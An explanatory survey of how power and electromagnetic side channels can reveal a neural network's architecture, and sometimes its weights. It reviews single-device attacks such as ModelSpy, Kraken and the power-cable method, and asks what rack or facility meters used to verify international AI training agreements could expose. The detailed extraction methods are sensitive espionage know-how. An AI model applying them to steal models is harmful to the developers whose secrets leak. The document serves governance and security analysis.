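# What power and electromagnetic measurements of thousands of accelerators reveal about a neural network's architecture

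## Side channels, large training runs and the path of power through a data centre

A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as power draw or radio emission, that carries information about what a machine computes. Cryptographers have long used side channels to extract secret keys from chips, and since about 2018 researchers have applied the same methods to neural networks. *SoK*, a survey of that work by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), lists more than a dozen experiments that recovered some or all of a network's architecture from the side channels of a single device. Recovering an architecture means inferring the number, types and sizes of a network's layers, but not its weights, which are the numbers the network learns.

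A large training run uses thousands of accelerators, the chips that do neural network arithmetic, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs. Some proposals for checking international agreements on AI would place meters on racks and on whole data centres, so each reading would be the total power drawn by all the machines behind the meter. How much of a network's architecture could an observer still work out from that total?

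### Why an inspector would want a meter

An agreement that limits AI training needs a way to detect violations. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China, neither of which would take the other's word that it complies. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²².

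*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with such agreements. One uses analogue sensors outside the chips to log power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. An operator can falsify its own chips' reports more easily than readings from sensors that belong to somebody else, and these sensors could be added to existing data centres.

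The readings would be used for what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The verifier (the inspecting party) estimates how much computing a site did, works out how much of it the operator's declared jobs account for, and checks whether the remainder is large enough to hide a forbidden run. One version converts measured energy into an estimated number of operations. Another compares the detailed pattern of power over time with the pattern the declared job should produce.

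Side-channel measurements are appealing partly because they may expose fewer secrets than having inspectors read the code on the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the code reveals architectures and weights, which a government might one day guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They would rather classify a chip's activity from outside measurements and learn as little else as possible.

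The inspected party may worry that a meter will reveal too much. Baker and colleagues warn that a sensor could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, and suggest that the parties agree on simple open designs, scan the devices physically and cap the data that leaves the site. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty. Scanning for hidden functions does not help if a sensor works as agreed but its ordinary readings reveal the architecture. Capping outgoing data helps more in that case, provided that the raw trace stays on site and only a verdict leaves.

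Verifiers also have a reason to want more detailed readings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a check in which the verifier first records one accelerator's current during permitted work and later flags any departure from those recordings. Such a check works only if different workloads leave distinguishable traces, which someone trying to steal an architecture would also look for.

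### Why current and fields depend on the work

Chips compute by switching transistors. Each wire and transistor gate holds a little charge while it sits at the voltage that stands for a 1, so a switch from 0 to 1 draws charge from the power supply, and a switch back lets it drain away. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all modern chips:

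P = αCV²f + P_stat

Here C is the total capacitance of the logic (how much charge it holds per volt), V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency, and P_stat the power that the chip draws even when nothing switches. The activity factor α is the fraction of the capacitance that switches in a clock cycle, and it depends on the program. A large matrix multiplication keeps most of the arithmetic circuits busy, while an accelerator waiting for data from the network leaves them idle. The values of the numbers also affect α, because they determine how many bits flip.

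The energy an operation uses depends on the number format and on how far the data travel across the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham cite component estimates for an older manufacturing process that range from 0.03 to 100 picojoules per operation. A trace therefore depends on the kind of arithmetic the chip does as well as the amount. This makes the trace ambiguous, since a few high-energy operations can draw the same power as many low-energy ones.

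Power is voltage times current, and the voltage supplied to an accelerator stays nearly constant, so the current through the board's power cables rises and falls with the work. This current produces a magnetic field, and a coil or antenna near the board can detect changes in it. Power and electromagnetic measurements therefore reflect the same switching, though a field measurement depends much more on the probe's position.

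### What happens in one iteration

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer transforms what it receives, usually by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and passes the result to the next. The weights are learned in training, whereas hyperparameters are settings that people choose. Some hyperparameters, such as the batch size, control training. The ones that matter for architecture recovery set the network's shape, such as the number of layers and the width of each. For example, the network that Kimpson ran for the supply-current tests was a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It had 8 layers, a width of 1,024 and 168 million parameters, the learned numbers that include the weights. The number of layers and the width are part of its architecture, and recovering them would not reveal any of the 168 million parameter values.

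Training adjusts the weights in repeated steps. In the forward pass, a batch of data runs through the layers from first to last, and a loss function scores the output. In the backward pass, the computation runs through the layers in reverse and works out the gradient g, which records how the loss would change with each weight. The optimizer update then changes the weights:

W_new = W_old + u(g)

where the rule u may also take earlier gradients into account. An iteration is one full training step: forward passes, backward passes, gradient exchange and weight update. Inference, the everyday use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass.

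The data for one iteration often exceed what an accelerator's memory can handle at once, so engineers split them into smaller slices called micro-batches. The accelerator runs the forward and backward passes on each micro-batch, adds up the gradients, and updates the weights once at the end. Seen from outside, the work therefore has a nested rhythm in which each iteration contains micro-batches, each micro-batch contains a forward and a backward pass, and each pass runs through the network's layers.

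These stages draw different amounts of power. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single NVIDIA H200 accelerator. They found that the optimizer update, which appears as a brief, deep dip in power, does the most to make training recognisable. They attribute the dip to the chip moving weights and gradients through memory during the update instead of multiplying matrices.

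### How thousands of accelerators share the work

The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, and one accelerator would take far too long to train them. Engineers therefore divide the work in several ways at once, and each way makes different accelerators wait for one another at different moments. These divisions determine which accelerators do the same thing at the same time, which strongly affects the readings of a meter that records only a total.

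**Tensor parallelism** splits the matrices inside each layer across a small group of accelerators, often those in a single server. Each accelerator multiplies the same input by its own part of the matrix, and the group must combine the partial results before any member can continue. Transformer layers usually require this twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass for every micro-batch, so the group moves through the layers almost in step.

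**Pipeline parallelism** splits the network by depth. One group of accelerators holds the first few layers, the next group holds the following few, and so on. Each group, or stage, waits for the previous stage's results for a micro-batch, and in the backward pass it waits for the next stage's. Several micro-batches are in the pipeline at any moment, so stage four may be working on the second micro-batch while stage one is already on the fifth. At the start and end of an iteration, some stages are idle while the pipeline fills or drains. Neighbouring stages pass results once per micro-batch in each direction.

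**Data parallelism** splits each batch of data among replicas. A replica is a group of accelerators that together hold one copy of the model. In the basic form, replicas work independently until the end of the iteration, when they average their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce. The accelerators then wait, because none can begin the next iteration until all have finished the exchange, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Engineers can overlap part of the exchange with the backward pass, but in most such jobs a substantial pause remains.

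Scher and Thiergart calculate the size of the data transfers for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Most of its training used replicas of 128 accelerators, which could be arranged, for instance, as 16 pipeline stages with 8 accelerators each. If each gradient takes 16 bits, each replica has to send and receive about 810 gigabytes in every iteration.

The gradient exchange also makes large training runs highly visible in power records. According to Choukse and colleagues, an accelerator can draw close to its rated maximum power while it computes and close to its idle level while it communicates, and because all accelerators in the job pause together, the power draw of racks and whole buildings swings too. The exchange lines up all replicas once per iteration, but nothing comparable lines up their individual layers. Replicas with the same hardware and workload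 will reach a given layer at roughly the same moment, but whether that is close enough for the layers to line up depends on how long a layer lasts.

### From the chip to the utility meter

An accelerator chip runs at around one volt and can draw hundreds of amperes. Voltage regulators on the same board produce that low voltage from the higher one that the supply cables deliver. The cables come from the rack's power supplies, which convert alternating current to direct current. Power distribution units feed these supplies, splitting power among racks or servers. The next stages upstream are uninterruptible power supplies, whose batteries bridge an outage, transformers that step down the grid's voltage, and the utility's meter at the edge of the site. The order and number of stages differ between sites. Several stages store or convert energy, which smooths the chip's power signal on its way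 out.

An observer could place a sensor at almost any point along this path:

| Place | Instrument | What one reading covers |
|---|---|---|
| At the chip | Magnetic probe, or an adapter between chip and power supply | One accelerator |
| Supply cables of the board | Clamp-on current probe | One accelerator with its memory and regulators |
| Distribution unit | Electricity meter on one outlet | One server |
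| Rack input | Rack meter | All servers, switches and fans in the rack |
| Backup supply or transformer | Electricity meter or clamp | A row, a hall or a building |
| Utility connection | Facility meter | The whole site, with cooling |
| Air near the racks | Antenna, microphone or thermal camera | A mixture of whatever is close by |

The further a sensor is from the accelerators, the more unrelated equipment it measures. Even within a server, accelerators account for only somewhat more than half of the provisioned power in NVIDIA's GB200 system, according to Choukse and colleagues. This complicates compute accounting, and Baker and colleagues note that finer measurements give smaller errors. But a few standard meters are enough for a whole data centre, while measuring individual chips may require redesigning the server to fit an adapter for each one. Covering every data-centre accelerator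 would take millions of devices.

For that reason, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect that realistic agreements would seldom give inspectors access to single boards. They foresee meters at the rack or facility input that take roughly ten readings a second, a millionth as many as Gargiulo and Kulp's board probe. The two instruments also cover different frequencies, since the probe responds only to signals of 34 cycles per second or more, while a meter taking ten readings a second can capture only those up to five. The probe can still show slower rhythms indirectly, through the rise and fall of the fast ripple. Success with one instrument is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the other would succeed.

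### A ladder of recoverable details

What an observer might learn about a training run falls on a ladder, from the coarsest fact to the finest:

1. **Training is running.** The observer can tell training from inference and from work that has nothing to do with AI. Much of the time a verifier wants only this.
2. **The iteration cadence.** This is the number of iterations per second. A cycle that repeats regularly puts a narrow peak, or line, in the power spectrum, which shows how much of a signal's variation falls at each frequency. The cadence depends on model size, batch size, hardware and the form of parallelism all at once, so on its own it constrains the architecture only loosely.
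3. **Phases and micro-batches within an iteration.** The observer can separate forward and backward passes, gradient exchange and optimizer update, and count the micro-batches.
4. **Layer count, types and sizes.** This is architecture recovery.
5. **The weights.** In the survey by Horváth and colleagues, every method that extracts weights either recovers the architecture first or assumes that the attacker has it. The traces of different layers can differ visibly, whereas a different weight changes only which bits flip, so attackers usually need statistics over many measurements of the same computation. Training makes that harder still, since every update changes the weights.

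A verifier mostly needs the information on the first two rungs, while an operator's secrets are mostly on the last two, so an ideal meter would reveal only the first two. A given meter may reveal some rungs and not others, because the details differ in how long they last and how many accelerators show them at once. The pause at the end of an iteration involves the whole job, whereas a single layer's computation is far shorter and happens while other pipeline stages are working on other layers. The cadence of iterations should therefore remain much more visible in the summed signal than the layer structure, but the size of the difference depends on timing, the equipment in the power path and the meter.

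Whether the signal survives depends on the rung, and so does the kind of evidence available. Operators have directly recorded the power swings of large training jobs. For the fourth rung, nobody appears to have published an architecture recovery from a rack or facility measurement of a large training run, so any judgement has to combine experiments on single devices with calculations of what happens to their signals on the way to the meter.

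## Single-device experiments with electromagnetic emissions

The first experiments on electromagnetic fields around a chip used very small networks on slow processors. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) attacked networks on two microcontrollers, simple processors like those in wearables and cameras. They recovered the number of layers, the number of neurons (a layer's individual outputs), the weights, and the activation functions, which are the nonlinear steps after the multiplications. To get a clean signal, they opened the chip package and held a probe over the bare chip. They also knew the inputs to the network.

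A microcontroller does its multiplications one after another, so some of the network's structure is visible in the trace. In the 2018 preprint of the work, *CSI Neural Network*, the trace of a small network with six neurons in its hidden layer shows the same pattern six times, a burst of multiplications followed by an activation function. Batina and colleagues identified the activation function by how long it took. ReLU, which only replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds, whereas softmax, which needs exponentials, took about 814. The boundaries between layers were harder to find, because a neuron in the second layer looks much like one in the first. The researchers therefore tested each neuron under two assumptions, that it received the network's inputs or that it received the outputs of earlier neurons, and kept the assumption that correlated better with the trace.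 The deepest network in the preprint had three hidden layers with a total of 16 neurons.

The layers of a modern language model are just as easy to see if the processor is slow enough. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer. They placed a probe on the underside of the board, directly beneath the processor. The trace of one generated token (a word or part of a word) shows the model's 16 transformer layers in a row, followed by the large multiplication that scores every possible next token. They wanted to recover the text rather than the architecture, and could tell which of 50 sensitive words the model had produced with 97.2% accuracy.

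GPUs are harder to analyze from their electromagnetic emissions because they do thousands of operations at once. Horváth and colleagues warn in their survey that an attacker often cannot simply count the layers in a raw trace from such parallel hardware.

### Reading a GPU from two metres away

The magnetic field around a component fades quickly with distance, so many experiments place the sensor against the component. Maia, Xiao and colleagues, for example, placed a $3 sensor on a GPU's power cable. Radio waves travel further, and GPUs emit them as a side effect of high-frequency switching in their clocks and voltage regulators.

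In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues, mainly from Clemson University, measured emissions related to the memory clock, at around 1,700 MHz, with an antenna two metres from a computer containing an NVIDIA RTX 2080, a consumer graphics card. These emissions grow stronger and weaker as the GPU reads and writes its memory, and different types of layer use memory differently. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, leaves an arc-shaped trace that starts with strong oscillations and ends in a gap, while a fully connected layer leaves a more even band. Liang and colleagues could identify the main layers of two standard image-recognition networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, by eye, even through a 16-centimetre wall of drywall.

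The researchers estimated a layer's size from how long it lasted. At one input size, a layer with 32 filters of 3×3 pixels lasted about 14,200 samples of the recording, one with 64 filters 27,500 and one with 128 filters 52,800, and repeated runs varied by less than 3%. But some very different layers last almost equally long. The durations for 64 filters of 3×3 overlapped with those for 256 filters of 5×5 that moved four pixels at a time, so one run was not always enough to tell the two apart.

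Layers that ran only briefly barely showed up in the signal. Liang and colleagues had to infer the pooling layers, which shrink the image between convolutions, because the next convolution took about half as long. With 28×28-pixel images, the GPU did so little work that they could not distinguish the layers. They described the work as preliminary and tested it on a few networks.

### ModelSpy

ModelSpy uses a trained neural network, instead of a person, to interpret the emissions. Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented it in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* at NDSS, a computer-security conference, in February 2026. It is the most complete of these attacks on architecture, and it works from several metres away.

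**The signal.** Xiao and colleagues describe the emission as a product of two signals:

s_EM(t) = s_carrier(t) · s_DNN(t)

The carrier, s_carrier, is a fast oscillation from parts such as voltage regulators, memory clocks and memory-refresh circuits. The other factor, s_DNN, rises and falls with the neural network's memory traffic. This is amplitude modulation, as in AM radio, where the strength of a steady wave follows the sound. A receiver can discard the carrier and keep the slow changes in its strength.

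Xiao and colleagues tuned their receiver to 5 GHz, although the memory clocks of the tested GPUs ran above 6 GHz, beyond its range. This worked because the emissions cover a wide band. Manufacturers vary clock frequencies slightly to avoid strong interference at any single frequency, and abrupt changes in memory traffic spread the energy further. The researchers could detect the same inference anywhere between 5 and 6 GHz, and chose 5 GHz because it lies just below the Wi-Fi band.

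They recorded eight million samples a second but reduced these to 10,000 a second for the analysis. The information about the architecture therefore lay in changes slower than 5,000 cycles per second, even though the carrier oscillates about a million times faster. Capturing these changes requires much slower sampling than the radio frequency suggests, but still far faster than a rack or facility meter that takes ten readings a second. Such a meter would take about one reading during the average recording, which lasted 0.12 seconds.

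**Training the attack.** Like most such methods, ModelSpy depends on profiling, which means training the recovery method on labelled traces from hardware the attacker controls. This is difficult because a 100-layer network can take about 10⁷⁰ forms with only five types of layer, and the same layer can leave different traces depending on which algorithm the software chooses. Labelling enough radio recordings by hand would be very laborious, because they are not marked with the times when the GPU moves from one layer to the next.

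Xiao and colleagues worked around this by using logs of memory traffic. NVIDIA's profiling software can record this traffic on the attacker's machine, along with the exact start and end times of each layer. The logs are a good substitute for radio recordings because the radio signal largely follows memory traffic. The team first trained ModelSpy on logs from 2,300 architectures, then refined it with radio recordings from 260 others, and tested it on another 260 not used in training. Without the memory logs, its accuracy was about five percentage points lower for layer types and eight points lower for layer settings.

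ModelSpy reconstructs a network in two steps. It first assigns a layer type to every moment of the trace, using the whole recording so that it can interpret a noisy stretch from what comes before and after. Small specialised networks then estimate each layer's hyperparameters, such as the filter size of a convolutional layer or the width and number of attention heads of a transformer layer. Each estimate is the most frequent answer across all the samples in the layer, which is one reason long layers are easier to estimate than short ones.

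The ModelSpy tests covered five consumer GPUs from NVIDIA's RTX 30 and 40 series and networks with 2 to 152 layers. The antenna was normally one metre from the computer. Averaged over the five GPUs, ModelSpy assigned the right layer type to 97.6% of the time steps and got 94.0% of the hyperparameters right.

The 97.6% is a share of time, so a few long layers can outweigh many short ones. Xiao and colleagues also report an edit distance, which is the number of layers that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the recovered sequence, divided by the length of the true sequence. The average was 0.14. For ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network, it was 0.20, or one correction for every five layers. The two measures differ even more for the power-cable method of Maia and colleagues, which Xiao and colleagues retrained on their own radio recordings for comparison. It labelled 87.1%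 of the time steps correctly but had an edit distance of 0.49.

An imperfect copy of an architecture can still be useful. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four image-recognition networks from the recovered descriptions and trained them on the same data as the originals. The copies' accuracy was within about one percentage point of the originals' accuracy.

**What makes it fail.** Accuracy fell when conditions differed from those in training, as the results of Xiao and colleagues show:

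| Test condition | Time steps with the right layer type | Correct hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five GPUs, one metre | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| RTX 3060 Ti alone, one metre | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Wi-Fi access point two metres from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| Wi-Fi access point one metre from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Antenna five metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
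| Antenna seven metres away | 42.3% | not stated |
| Trained on GPUs of the other generation (average) | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| Trained with PyTorch, tested with TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |

The drop between five and seven metres is steep. In open air the amplitude of a radio wave is inversely proportional to distance, so the signal at seven metres should be only about 29% weaker than at five. Reflections make this estimate less reliable indoors, but the result suggests that the method can tolerate little further signal loss once noise is comparable to the signal. A better antenna can partly compensate for the loss, and in a preliminary test with a parabolic antenna the attack worked from more than ten metres.

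The Wi-Fi access point was a fairly mild source of interference. Its channel was centred 180 MHz above the receiver's frequency, and at two metres it made almost no difference. Another GPU would interfere more because it emits in the same band with the same kind of modulation, and a hall contains thousands of them. Xiao and colleagues suggest a similar defence, in which the owner runs dummy networks on the same GPU to mask the real one.

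The last two rows matter most for an attacker who does not know the target's equipment. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common neural network libraries, carry out the same layer in different ways. Training on both brought the accuracy on TensorFlow back up to 95.0%, so an attacker who can obtain the target's software can overcome this difference. A company that writes its own code for its accelerators would be harder to attack, since outsiders could not collect traces of that code. ModelSpy also performs poorly on layer designs that are missing from its training data, such as convolutions with even-sized filters. A new kind of layer, perhaps the most valuable secret in an architecture, would therefore be especially hard to recover.

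### Kraken and the problem of parallel threads

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) targeted tensor cores, the circuits in NVIDIA's GPUs that specialise in matrix multiplication and do most of the arithmetic in language models. The attack was aimed at weights rather than architecture, but it is relevant to large training runs because it had to extract information from a sum of many simultaneous computations.

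The attack uses a standard technique called correlation power analysis. The attacker guesses the value of a weight and, knowing the inputs, predicts how many bits will flip when the chip stores the result of a multiplication. After many measurements with different inputs, the attacker checks how well each guess's predictions match the rise and fall of the signal, and the correct guess should match best.

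On a GPU, however, many threads (parallel streams of instructions) produce results at once. If the attacker predicts only one thread's activity, the activity of all the others is noise. Tensor cores make this worse by doing more in parallel.

Horvath and colleagues turned this to their advantage by modelling a whole group of threads. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose members start together and usually stay in step. In the instruction that the team studied, a warp multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, so they predicted the sum of all 16 results:

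P = Σᵢ HD(sᵢ, sᵢ′), for i = 1 to 16

Here sᵢ is the old content of a register (a small storage cell on the chip), sᵢ′ is the new content, and HD is the number of bits that differ between them. The prediction therefore includes activity that would otherwise be noise.

The researchers placed a probe over the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They reported needing an average of between 100,000 and 300,000 traces, compared with millions for an earlier attack on simpler GPU circuits. Each weight is used at several moments in a computation, and combining measurements from three of them reduced the number of traces needed for one weight to little more than 10,000. To keep the search manageable, they chose inputs that were mostly zero, so that only one unknown weight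 affected each result.

An observer can therefore use a sum of parallel signals if the parts depend on the same secret, if the observer can predict how each part depends on it, and if the parts act at nearly the same time. Within a warp, the hardware synchronizes the parts. Horvath and colleagues averaged the signal over three to five clock cycles to absorb small delays, which is roughly three to five nanoseconds at the chip's speed of 920 MHz. Separate accelerators are not synchronized nearly that precisely. However, recovering layers would require much less precise timing than recovering weights, because a layer lasts far longer than a clock cycle.

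The team also measured from further away, running Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, with an antenna first 25 centimetres from the chip and then 100 centimetres away behind a sheet of glass. This time they tuned to the GPU's core clock frequency because the arithmetic runs close to it, even though the memory emissions were much stronger. The far-field recordings clearly showed the number of generated tokens, since each token takes one pass through the network. Larger batches made the passes longer, though not in proportion.

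Weights were much harder to recover at that distance. Horvath and colleagues assumed that they knew seven of the eight weights in a calculation, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. After two million traces at 100 centimetres, the true value ranked first in one of the three weight matrices tested, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. This is evidence of a leak, but the team calls exploiting it "not yet practical". They also assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, so the experiment did not test whether it could be recovered at 100 centimetres.

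Recovering all of a network's weights is much harder, even from close up. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who sees the bit flips without measurement noise. The attacker needed 5,000 traces to copy a simple eight-layer network well enough to match its accuracy, and even 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million traces. The task is hard partly because data become less varied as they pass through a network, which leaves the attacker less to compare in the deeper layers.

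### The conditions these experiments share

Most of these attacks rely on the attacker's prior knowledge. Horváth and colleagues report that the work they survey generally assumes the attacker can get close to unprotected hardware, can record and analyse its traces, and has an identical device for profiling. ModelSpy relaxes the last assumption, but its accuracy drops considerably.

Attackers also assume that the target follows common designs. This narrows the search a great deal, because the amount of work in a layer does not determine its shape. For a convolution, the number of multiplications is

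M = k_h · k_w · C

where k_h and k_w are the height and width of the filter and C is the number of positions at which the chip applies it. Different combinations can give the same C and M. Horváth and colleagues measured one such pair, filters of 3×4 and 4×3, and found that their traces still differed, so the signal contains more than a count of operations. But an attacker who assumes that all filters are square, as the surveyed methods do, will never consider either of them.

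The attacks on GPUs used consumer cards or small embedded modules rather than the accelerators found in large data centres, and each targeted a single GPU during inference. Training adds backward passes, gradient exchanges and weight updates, so an attacker would need new profiles. Training might also help an observer, because the same sequence of layers repeats in every iteration and averaging many repetitions could reduce the noise, but none of these experiments tested this.

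Xiao and colleagues did not recover the architecture of a network that runs across several GPUs. They recorded traces of Llama and other language models, in which they expect ModelSpy to find the attention and feed-forward layers, the two main parts of a transformer. They note that larger models are often divided among GPUs by pipeline parallelism, so each GPU emits the signal of only some of the layers. They propose using several antennas to isolate each GPU's signal, but leave this to future work. A rack or facility meter does not separate the signals of individual GPUs.

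## Single-device experiments with supply current and power readings

A probe on an accelerator's power cable measures almost the same thing as a rack meter, the electricity flowing into the equipment. Experiments on a single device can show how much information an observer loses as the readings become slower, though not what happens when many signals add up.

If two layers both run between consecutive readings, the trace does not show them separately. Recovering the architecture therefore depends on the number of readings per layer, and that number varies with both the instrument's sampling rate and the processor's speed. The experiments below range from ten million readings per second down to one.

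They also differ in what the attacker has to find out. In closed-set recovery, the attacker has recordings of a list of known networks and picks the one that best matches the trace. In open-set recovery, the attacker reconstructs, layer by layer, a network that is not among the recordings. Open-set recovery takes far more information. A perfect choice among nine candidates supplies log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, while specifying the layer sequence of a 100-layer network takes about 230 bits, given the 10⁷⁰ possibilities that ModelSpy counts for five types of layer. Only open-set recovery would reveal a developer's secret architecture, because an attacker would have no recordings of it.

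### Which frequencies carry the signal

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded at the highest rate, sampling the supply current of their H200 about ten million times a second. They published 930 five-second traces of ordinary work. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each run ten times in inference and ten times in each of three forms of training. The other 250 came from 25 workloads unrelated to AI, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle GPU.

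A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, separated AI from other work and training from inference. Its input was 30 numbers computed from each trace, most of which describe how the signal's variation divides among frequencies. None depends on the absolute size of the current. The forest classified 97% of the traces correctly, whereas always guessing "training" would have been right for 55%. None of the models used for testing appeared in its training data.

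The classifier in this experiment assigned each workload one of three labels, none of which named a model or a layer, so it did not recover any architecture. To work on unfamiliar models, it must also have relied on features the models share, which would not help distinguish one architecture from another.

Nearly all the variation in the current was slow. Frequencies above 20 kHz (20,000 cycles per second) held less than 0.5% of the signal's power during forward passes, backward passes and inference, and about 1.5% during optimizer updates. The phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz. Accuracy therefore fell very little when Gargiulo and Kulp used 256 times fewer samples, and the classifier was still right for 94.6% of the traces. The reduced rate, about 38,000 samples a second, is still 3,800 times that of a meter that takes ten readings a second. The highest-frequency 1% of the signal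 could still help find layers, because short operations contribute little power but may mark where one layer ends. Deliberate disguise lowers some of the detection rates.

Kimpson measured a similar concentration on the same type of GPU, with 99.3% of the variance of a training trace below 20 kHz. These recordings, 23.4 hours in all, also help to show how much traces differ between workloads and whether the same workload produces the same trace on another day, both of which matter when matching a new trace against old ones.

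Different workloads left different traces, but the margin was small. Kimpson's detector scores each five-second window by how much it differs from recordings of permitted work. Permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only in the first window of each text-generation run. One network can also leave several different traces, because reading a prompt keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, while generating text mostly involves waiting for memory. When the reference recordings omitted prompt reading, the detector flagged every window of prompt reading, although the same network was running.

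The detector's score did not distinguish training from other undeclared work. The detector flagged a run that computed and discarded every weight update, just as it flagged real training. All the AI recordings came from one small network, so they cannot show whether two similar architectures would produce distinguishable traces.

Signatures were stable over several days if the reference also covered several days, in which case the detector wrongly flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows on a new day. Kimpson also tried references taken from about four minutes of a single run. With these, the detector flagged an average of 29% of text-generation windows from other days, compared with 11% of the remaining windows from the same run. The GPU, probe and network were unchanged throughout, so an attacker who profiles an accelerator in one session could also face some drift.

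### Recovering layers from a power cable

The founding result for large networks came from *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021). Earlier attacks had mostly dealt with networks of fewer than 20 layers on small processors. Maia and colleagues held a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of the GPU's power cable and sampled it at 47 kHz. This captures changes up to about 23 kHz, half the sampling rate, and so covers the band where Gargiulo and Kulp later found nearly all of the H200's signal.

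The method relies on the GPU running each operation in a network, such as a convolution or an activation function, as a separate program that starts only when the previous one has finished. The GPU idles briefly between operations, so the current drops sharply, and these drops mark the boundaries. Within an operation, the signal depends much more on the kind of operation than on the numbers it processes. The attacker has to submit a fairly large batch of inputs, around 64 to 96 images for typical photo-recognition networks, because a small batch leaves many of the GPU's cores idle and weakens the signal.

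Like ModelSpy, the method first labels every sample of the trace with an operation and then estimates each layer's hyperparameters. Maia and colleagues trained it on 500 networks run on their own GPU. The estimates use the duration and average levels of a layer's part of the trace, as well as the part that follows, because the work in an activation or pooling step depends on the size of the layer's output.

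Separate estimates for each layer can contradict one another, so the final step fits them jointly. If xᵢ* is the first estimate of hyperparameter i, the method searches for whole numbers xᵢ that minimise

Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

subject to the condition that the layers fit together. The output of each layer must have the size that the next layer expects, and every convolution must satisfy

s_out = (s_in + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1) / a + 1, rounded down

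Here s_in and s_out are the widths of the input and output images, k is the width of the filter, and p is the width of the border added around the image. The stride a is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, and the dilation d is the spacing between the pixels it covers, usually 1. For example, a filter 3 pixels wide with a stride of 1 and a border of 1 turns a 32-pixel image into another 32-pixel image. If the first estimates give an output of 33 pixels, at least one of them is wrong. The fit finds the smallest overall adjustment to the estimates that removes such contradictions from the whole network.

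On NVIDIA's Titan V GPU, the first step labelled 96.8% of the samples correctly. It recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of the 64 test networks, none of which were in the training data. The average edit distance was 0.118, or about one correction for every eight operations. Estimates of convolution settings such as filter size and stride were 96% to 97% accurate. Maia and colleagues then rebuilt seven standard image-recognition networks from their traces and trained them, and the copies performed almost as well as the originals.

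Most errors occurred on short operations. Samples from convolutions received the right label 99.6% of the time, but samples from sigmoid activation functions only 51% of the time. The team expected slower sampling to make activation functions and small matrix multiplications difficult to capture adequately. The trace shows only the order of the operations, not which output feeds which input, so the method assumes that the network is a simple chain without complicated branches.

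A second graphics card of the same model gave nearly the same results as the card used for training. When the training data came only from other GPU models, the share of correctly labelled samples ranged from 94% for a card with closely related models in the training set to 61% for an older card.

Two of the tests are relevant to meters that add up several machines. In computers with several GPUs, the team could isolate the target's signal as long as the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart, but a rack meter has no such separation. The team also ran a single unrelated workload on the target GPU alongside the network. Accuracy fell below 50% once this workload occupied somewhat under half of the GPU, about as much as the target network did at its busiest. In a large training run, the other accelerators do related work at related times, so their signals could interfere more or less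 than this test suggests.

### Combining power with network traffic

Maia and colleagues recorded only inference. In *DNN Architecture Attacks via Network and Power Side Channels*, Dai, Guo and Wang (2024) recovered architectures during training, but on only three computers. Two desktop computers trained the model and a third combined their gradients. All the arithmetic ran on CPUs rather than GPUs.

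Dai and colleagues read the energy counters built into Intel's processors through software, without a probe. The counters give separate values for the processor cores and the memory. In *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025) class such software interfaces separately from physical probes. The interfaces need no equipment at the machine, but an operator could falsify the values.

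Dai and colleagues read the counters every 50 microseconds and also recorded the data passing between the computers. This traffic pauses while a computer runs its forward pass, so the attacker can tell roughly where in the power trace to look. Within the forward pass, memory power peaks whenever the processor loads the next layer. Dai and colleagues used these peaks to locate the layer boundaries with an average error of 2.45 milliseconds, about 1.5% of a layer's duration. This implies that a layer lasted around 160 milliseconds, enough time for more than 3,000 readings.

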